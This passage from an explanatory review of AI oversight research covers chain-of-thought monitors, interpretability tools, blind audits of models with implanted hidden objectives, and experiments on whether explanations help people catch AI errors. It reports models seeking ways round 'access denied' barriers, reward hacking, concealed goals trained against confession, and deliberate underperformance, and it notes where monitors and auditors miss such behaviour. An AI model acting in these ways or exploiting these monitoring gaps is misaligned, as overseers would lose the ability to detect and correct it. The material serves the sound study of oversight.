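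It also complicates the comparison between models. The same simulation produced 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, which OpenAI treats as evidence that Astra is better aligned. But OpenAI determined misalignment by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This problem matters less for tests of what the models did. In one of these, the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

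People can still correct the monitors. When OpenAI's researchers read the runs behind one apparent difference between the two models, they found that most of the monitor's misses were disagreements with the automatic grader, not cases of hidden reasoning. In some of these cases, Astra had relied on the user's approval, which a monitor with access only to the reasoning could not see.

### How people read reasoning

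Reviewers who receive escalated cases have to understand long texts of an unfamiliar kind. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) studied how people diagnose errors in reasoning. Participants found chains of thought too long, repetitive and poorly structured, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the text branched or included corrections. Some began with the model's plan and others with its key assumptions, and they checked steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge. One wanted a tool to review each step and flag possible errors. Shorter reasoning is not necessarily easier to read. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

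In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later "target" sentence. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 working on simple maths problems. To find the real influences, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the model write the target again, and checked whether its meaning changed. They then gave 50 targets to 80 people with university degrees, who had to choose the influential sentence for each target from four candidates. Participants could see how the target would begin if the influential sentence were deleted.

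The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy varied more with the model that wrote the reasoning. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

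In one example from the test, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Deleting that earlier sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the number in the problem. When the "Hmm" sentence was deleted, the model began with something else, but it may still have done the same calculation later.

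Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning texts rather than take them at face value. The experiment supports this for anyone who wants to reconstruct how a model reached its answer. It is weaker evidence about detecting misbehaviour, which can be easier. If a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program, a reviewer has reason to check the program, even without knowing which earlier sentence led the model to write this.

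Readers may also be less critical when they have nothing to check the reasoning against. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns that flawed chains of thought can foster blind trust among readers who miss the errors. Its user study introduced omissions, contradictions and invented details into a model's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with pictures. The paper argues that trust is especially risky with such questions because they have no clear right answer and readers tend to accept reasoning that fits their intuitions.

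None of these three studies asked people to find reward hacking or deception, so whether a person can reliably confirm or dismiss a monitor's flag remains largely untested.

### From activations to features and sentences

OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internals as an alternative to reading its reasoning. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. A single number usually has no clear meaning by itself. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network. They proceed roughly as follows:

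1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of patterns, called features, which it selects from a large stock.
3. For each feature, they collect the passages of text in which it is strongest.
4. A person or another language model reads these passages and writes a label for what they have in common.
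5. An auditor runs the model on new text and reads the labels of the features that are active.

In the second step, the autoencoder approximates the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

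The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose, for example, that only features 12 and 407 are active on the word "bill". Feature 12 is strongest in passages about parliaments, and feature 407 in passages that criticise governments. An auditor might then suspect that the model is about to criticise a law.

She would have reason to be careful, because a label summarises the passages in which a feature is strongest and may not fit the others. An active feature also shows that the model contains some information, but not that this information affects the output. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays.

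Other methods produce sentences instead of labels. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the oracle is a copy of the original model with some extra training. Researchers insert an activation from the model they are studying into the oracle's first layer, which works because activations in both models are lists of numbers of the same length. They then ask the oracle a question about the activation in ordinary language.

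The second paper used an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment, which the model might never state in writing. The researchers took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. They asked the oracle with the two options in both orders, in case it favoured the last one, and compared how strongly it leaned towards each answer.

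An oracle's answer is also text from a language model, so it can be plausible without being faithful. *Activation Oracles* tested its method on models trained to keep a secret, and on two of three tasks it matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's text. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who received no warning from such an oracle could not tell whether the model was harmless or the oracle had failed to read it. Natural language autoencoders, which the same paper describes, have a partial safeguard. One part turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A poor reconstruction suggests the description left something out.

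### Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers can test these methods by training a model to misbehave in secret and asking people who do not know the secret to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. People can therefore succeed at such a task, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often. If each team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 19% to 99%.

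Auditors did worse in another study. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform on purpose, and auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify them. Human audits are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned what a model is hiding cannot search for it again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had implanted the behaviours by training the models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and had then trained them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It ended each audit with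 ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent repeated each audit 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
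| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without it, the agent often failed to use the tools. In two thirds of the audits where the agent was able to make the audited model continue plain text, it never did.

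Tools that use the model's internals helped only with the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. For these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a large difference in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. Activation oracles led to 14 successes. Two of the tools with a helper model led to 15 each, so reading the internals was not essential.

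Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigating agent finds the "tool-to-agent gap". One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the test answers into its code. The autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In both cases the tool made the sign visible, but oversight failed at the step where the agent had to recognise what it meant.

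Tools could also produce false leads. When the researchers changed a model's activations to make it more honest, it often reported faults that it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

A human expert might interpret these signs better than the agent did, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Their models may also be easier to audit than a model that developed a fault by itself, because researchers implanted each behaviour with narrow training. The success rates do not account for false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had an implanted behaviour, and the agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right. A developer who audits a new model does not know whether it has a hidden objective, and has to decide which of ten suspicions, if any, justifies delaying its release.

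## Do explanations help people reject wrong AI advice?

Most overseers, like the radiologist, receive one output at a time from a finished system and have to accept or reject it without ever auditing the model. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help with that choice. Most measured how often people reached the right answer, which is not the same as how often they rejected a wrong one.

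### The standard experiment

In the standard experiment, everyone decides the same cases with different amounts of help. Some participants work alone. Others see the AI's answer to each case, sometimes with a confidence score, and the rest see the answer and an explanation. For example, a hospital could use 50 old scans whose correct readings it already knows. Some radiologists would see only the scans, others would also see the AI's label, "bleed" or "no bleed", and the rest would see the scans with the label and a heatmap. Researchers usually assign people to these conditions at random so that the groups are unlikely to differ much in skill.

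To learn what the heatmaps add, the hospital has to compare radiologists who see labels and heatmaps with radiologists who see only labels. If it compares them with radiologists who work alone, the labels could account for any gain.

Experiments differ in their tasks and scales, so researchers convert each result into a standardised mean difference before combining them:

standardised mean difference = (average with explanations − average without them) / standard deviation

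The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. Suppose radiologists with heatmaps classify 81.2% of scans correctly on average, those with only labels classify 80.4% correctly, and the standard deviation is 9 percentage points. The standardised mean difference is then 0.8 / 9, or about 0.09. The studies below use Hedges' g, a version that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences.

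By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a value of 0.5 means that a random person from the better group scores higher than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time. At 0.09, this happens about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

### Haag's meta-analysis

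The most recent synthesis of these experiments, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. Haag compared people who had AI advice with an explanation to people who had no help (4,589 participants) and to people who had the same kind of advice without an explanation (7,706 participants).

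| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
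| The same, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactual explanations only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People who received AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no help, but nearly all of that gain seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

Even the small estimated benefit of explanations may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after assignment. The estimated benefit was 0.05 in the seventeen studies with a low risk, 0.11 in the twelve that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk, a statistically significant difference. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). Explanations may still help, since the low-risk studies alone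 are compatible with a benefit of up to 0.14. But these studies give developers little reason to expect a heatmap to make users much more accurate.

No type of explanation did significantly better than another. Only feature attribution, such as heatmaps, did significantly better than unexplained advice, but its estimate is close to the others and their intervals are wide, so the results are no reason to prefer heatmaps to explanations that show similar examples.

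An earlier meta-analysis reached almost the same estimate. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined only nine articles and found a difference of 0.07 between explained and unexplained advice, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Four more years of experiments have narrowed that interval. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new study might lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so an average near zero can include some explanations that help and some that do harm.

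### How accuracy can hide missed errors

Haag measured accuracy, which can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's errors, as it did for the overseer who grew cautious after complaints about her overrides. Heatmaps could have the same effect in the hospital's experiment, as the invented numbers below show. In this example, each group made 1,000 decisions and the tool was right in 800 of them. The accuracies are the same as before, 80.4% and 81.2%, so the standardised mean difference is still 0.09.

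| | Labels only | Labels and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 800) | 704 | 752 |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 200) | 100 | 60 |
| Correct final decisions (of 1,000) | 804 | 812 |

In this example, the heatmaps make the radiologists more willing to accept any label, so they accept 48 more correct labels but also 40 more wrong ones. Their hit rate falls from 50% to 30%.

An explanation could produce the same gain in a better way, by helping the radiologists reject more wrong labels. If they had still accepted 704 right labels but rejected 108 wrong ones, they would also have made 812 correct decisions. A pooled figure of 0.09 is compatible with both patterns, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether heatmaps would make its patients safer.

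### People with AI against the better of the two

A hospital might also ask whether the radiologist and the tool do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

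People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. They also did better than AI alone by 0.30, though that difference was not significant. They did worse only when researchers compared them, in each experiment, with whichever did better there, people alone or AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. In the first, recognising fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's advice. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people would have done better by always following its advice. In the second, identifying birds in photos, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

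The same pattern held across the experiments. When AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, and when people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust their own opinion or the AI's.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The combination fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.25 in results where the AI gave an explanation and by 0.21 where it did not. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on other matters, such as how people and AI divide the work.

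That advice goes somewhat further than their evidence. They compared experiments that had explanations with other experiments that did not, and the two sets may differ in many other ways, such as task difficulty. Haag's comparison is stronger because it compares people with and without explanations within the same study, although it also found very little. Both meta-analyses also concern average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology it may be worth keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate, as long as the person reduces rare but very harmful errors. An explanation that helped with those errors could be valuable even if average accuracy stayed the same.

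### Explanations from generative AI

Most of the experiments so far involved older prediction models. The same team has since analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results could contribute to the second figure, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

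Here explanations do look useful, because people improved significantly more over working alone when the AI gave one (p = 0.002). This is probably the most encouraging result for language-model explanations, but it is weak evidence that they help people reject wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

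People also gained more in experiments where the AI was stronger than they were. A fluent text explanation could easily persuade people to follow the AI more often. With a strong AI, that would increase their gain over working alone even if they became no better at recognising its mistakes.

Another reason for caution about the analysis is that AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong averages or sample sizes in a further 30 papers. Neither check was independent or large enough to show how often the agents made mistakes.

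### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can tell whether explanations help people catch errors only if they report results separately for right and wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* after noticing that, in the earlier studies they reviewed where explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with explained advice 75% and the AI 87%. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

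Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same with 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for scores too high to reach by copying the AI.

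On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase this benefit. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answers and confidence scores, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the chosen answer.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in both cases, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving the averages similar. In signal detection terms, the explanations shifted people's criterion more than they improved their sensitivity.

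Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on its mistakes by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because people working alone got most of the reviews that the AI misjudged right. Participants learned after each review whether they had answered correctly, so after a few obvious AI mistakes they may have stopped trusting it so readily. If this is right, the explanation helped only people who already knew enough to judge the answer themselves.

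Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers replaced the automatic highlights with convincing phrases picked by hand. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones, but the hand-picked phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions. Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In the written comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 138 participants said they had used the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to validate the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they had used them to read faster.

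### Too much to look at

Explanations can hinder overseers in ways other than persuading them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a simple model that added up amounts for features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants could see exactly how it did this, while others saw only its prediction. Some versions used two features and others eight, but all predicted the same prices, so any difference in people's estimates must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

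Two of the twelve test apartments were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's workings had a reason to distrust these prices, because they could see that the model added a fixed amount for every bathroom.

People who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes less than people who saw only its predictions. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average. Seeing the workings of the two-feature model helped people anticipate its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. Understanding a model therefore seems to be a different skill from knowing when to overrule it.

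Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. Two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

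The doctors who found the asthma error in the pneumonia model also had a readable model, but they were looking for faults in it and could study one graph at a time. The people pricing apartments had to notice the fault while working out prices.

### Biased models and wrong explanations

Explanations of bad advice have also failed to help clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models advising them were deliberately biased. The biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding heatmaps did not significantly reduce this effect, even though they could show that a model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image. The result resembles that of the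 Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, in which professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer and colleagues gave 160 participants correct AI advice, sometimes with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations made people perform worse with the AI and left them with faulty reasoning when they later did the task without it. An experiment that measured only whether people followed the AI's answer would miss this later effect. It could matter a good deal for overseers, who rely on their own understanding of the task to catch the next error. A radiologist who learns from an incorrect explanation that bleeds usually have a certain shape may later overlook one with a different shape.

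### Evidence that explanations help

Some experiments with professionals have had better results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps with factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects and radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays. Both groups did better with heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone.

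Heatmaps helped these radiologists but did little for the clinicians in Jabbour's study, possibly because the tasks required different kinds of checking. A heatmap that highlights a suspected defect or lesion shows an expert where to look, and she can often see for herself whether anything is there. To recognise a biased model, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is medically irrelevant and then conclude that she should ignore the prediction. That takes more thought, and she has to know that models can fail in this way. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differed in other respects.

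Explanations can also help people judge their own abilities. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments with professionals who could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. In the other, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Before they started, some participants saw graphs of how each feature generally affected the AI's predictions, and three examples. The others received no explanation.

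The participants who saw the graphs became better at judging how well they could do the task. They delegated more cases to the AI and were better at choosing which ones to delegate. This happened mainly when the graphs showed that the AI reasoned differently from them, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might see that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and realise that her own judgment of new clients is less reliable than she had thought.

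This is good evidence that explanations can improve how people and AI divide work. It is less clear that they would help an overseer detect errors, because participants had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's prediction. An explanation that makes a loan officer doubt herself could make her less willing to reject a wrong output. The paper acknowledges that explanations may encourage overreliance if people's confidence diverges from their ability.

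### From online volunteers to trained operators

Much of this evidence comes from people who did short tasks online for a few dollars, and they may not behave like the staff of a hospital or power company. The meta-analyses suggest that this difference matters less than one might expect, at least for average performance. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the combination of people and AI fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. It fell short by 0.29 for online workers and by 0.14 for everyone else, but the intervals for those two estimates overlap widely. In their 2026 analysis, however, online workers gained significantly less from AI than other participants did, though this was another exploratory result.

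Experiments on professionals also had mixed results. Heatmaps helped the factory workers and radiologists Senoner studied, but explanations did little to protect the clinicians Jabbour studied from wrong advice. In the antidepressant experiment that the EDPS cites, a simple explanation of a wrong recommendation made clinicians' choices worse. Professional training is evidently not enough to make an explanation useful.

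Knowledge of the particular task seems to matter more than job title. People identified birds better than the AI did, and the two together did better than either alone. Online workers caught more of the AI's mistakes on book reviews when they had an explanation, apparently because they could see for themselves that the answers were wrong. A radiologist may be in the same position if the tool's errors are ones any radiologist would recognise, but not if they occur on scans that radiologists also find hard. As AI systems improve, fewer of their errors will be obvious. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone already did significantly better than people alone on tasks that involved choosing between options.

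The experiments also differ from real oversight, mostly in ways that make errors easier to catch. Bansal's participants learned after every case whether they had been right, while a radiologist may find out weeks later or never. The participants worked on the reviews for about 13 minutes, too short for the boredom and inattention that Bainbridge described. But trained operators have some advantages over volunteers, such as access to a patient's history and a stronger sense of the harm an error could do.

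The biggest difference may be how often the AI is wrong. Each of Bansal's participants judged 50 reviews, and the AI got 8 of them wrong. If a scan tool made errors on 2% of scans, a radiologist would have to read about 400 scans to see 8 errors. By then she would also have seen about 392 correct outputs, each of which might have had a convincing explanation.

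## What makes people better at catching AI errors?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people judge an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is right. Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer and barely change the time and effort needed to check it, which Fok and Weld think is why so few experiments have found a benefit.

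### A maze and a scan

Suppose an AI answers that a large maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can follow the line instead. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and she doesn't need to know anything about the AI to confirm it. If the line crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may have another way through.

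Suppose a scan tool outputs "bleed" and a heatmap colours a patch behind the left temple. The patch shows the radiologist what raised the tool's score, but she has to read the scan much as she would anyway to find out whether it is blood. The heatmap may save her some searching, which could be why heatmaps helped the radiologists in Senoner's experiment. A heatmap can also reveal an obviously bad reason, such as a patch outside the skull. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because a wrong answer often comes with a credible reason. A bad reason doesn't prove the answer wrong either, so she still has to read the scan.

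Whether people can use an explanation to check an AI's answer also depends on the question. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit doesn't show whether another is closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A path drawn through a maze would prove the answer even if the AI had guessed the exit and worked out the path afterwards. But an auditor looking for spurious cues still needs a faithful explanation.

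An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and an AI 10% of the time. If she can always recognise the AI's right answers and sorts the remaining images herself, she gets 82% right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld also classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld made the classification when the results were already known, and the five successes covered only four question-answering tasks and a maze.

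### Changing the cost of checking

The maze study was by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that overreliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

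Across five experiments, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. When it was wrong, any path it showed went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | A drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. |
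| Form of the explanation | People overrelied more when the path was a list of moves ("left, left, up") than when it was a line on the maze. The list was no better than having no explanation. |
| Visibility of the error | When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. |
| Reward | People overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. |
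| Value placed on explanations | People valued explanations more, in money, when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read. |

The results mostly fit the theory. A small maze takes so little effort to solve that a drawn path saves almost nothing. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't. The benefit in large mazes appeared again in the experiment on rewards. The comparison between lines and lists is weaker because the researchers recruited the list readers separately, at a later date, instead of assigning everyone at random.

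Mazes are also an unusually favourable case. Anyone can see when a line goes through a wall, but radiologists have no simple rule for recognising that a coloured patch is wrong. Software that can detect a path crossing a wall and turn it blue can also reject the answer without a person's help, so overseers are most useful for errors that software cannot detect.

The inequality may also explain why people check good systems less. If a tool's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the expected gain from each check falls by a factor of ten, so the overseer has as much reason to check as before only if checking takes a tenth of the effort or errors are ten times more serious. Her employer can change her incentives by rewarding her for the errors she catches, but a correct reading may still matter much more to the patient than to her.

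### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer. For instance, a system can ask for a person's own decision before it shows the AI's suggestion. The person can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three "forcing" conditions, which delayed an AI's advice, with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. In the forcing conditions, people either decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. Others saw the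 AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing therefore made people more cautious about good advice as well as bad. Even with forcing, they did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI.

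The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to perform better with designs they liked and trusted less. Staff might therefore catch fewer errors if their employer chose the interface they preferred.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. The researchers gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

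People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than people who considered changes. However, no group differed significantly from people who answered neither kind of question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but their results show only that it worked better than considering changes. Participants again preferred the less effective design, rating the questions about changes more helpful.

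### Stated uncertainty

A confidence score can help an overseer decide where to spend her time. Suppose a scan tool makes 200 errors in 10,000 scans, and the radiologist has time to reread 1,000. If she picks them at random, she will find about 20 errors. If the 1,000 scans with the lowest confidence contain half of the errors, she could find up to 100 by rereading those instead. The other 100 errors would have higher confidence scores, and she might be less likely to question them than if she had seen no scores.

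There is little evidence that showing people the AI's confidence helps in practice. In one condition, Buçinca and colleagues showed people the AI's explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, its confidence. People did not do significantly better than with the explanation alone. Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis did not find that confidence scores enabled people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. Bansal's experiments cannot isolate the effect of showing confidence, because everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence.

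### Sources and contradictions

A language model can make a factual answer easier to check by linking to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. The model's answers came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. The last column below gives d′, which I calculated from the two rates.

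| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources only | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

With neither explanations nor sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the model's wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only sources without explanations clearly raised the share of wrong answers people rejected, and they also led people to reject fewer right answers. Even so, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

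One reason is that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people opened one, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but did not open any. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). The people who chose to open sources may have been more careful anyway, so this comparison does not show how much opening them helped. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy to the many people who never open them.

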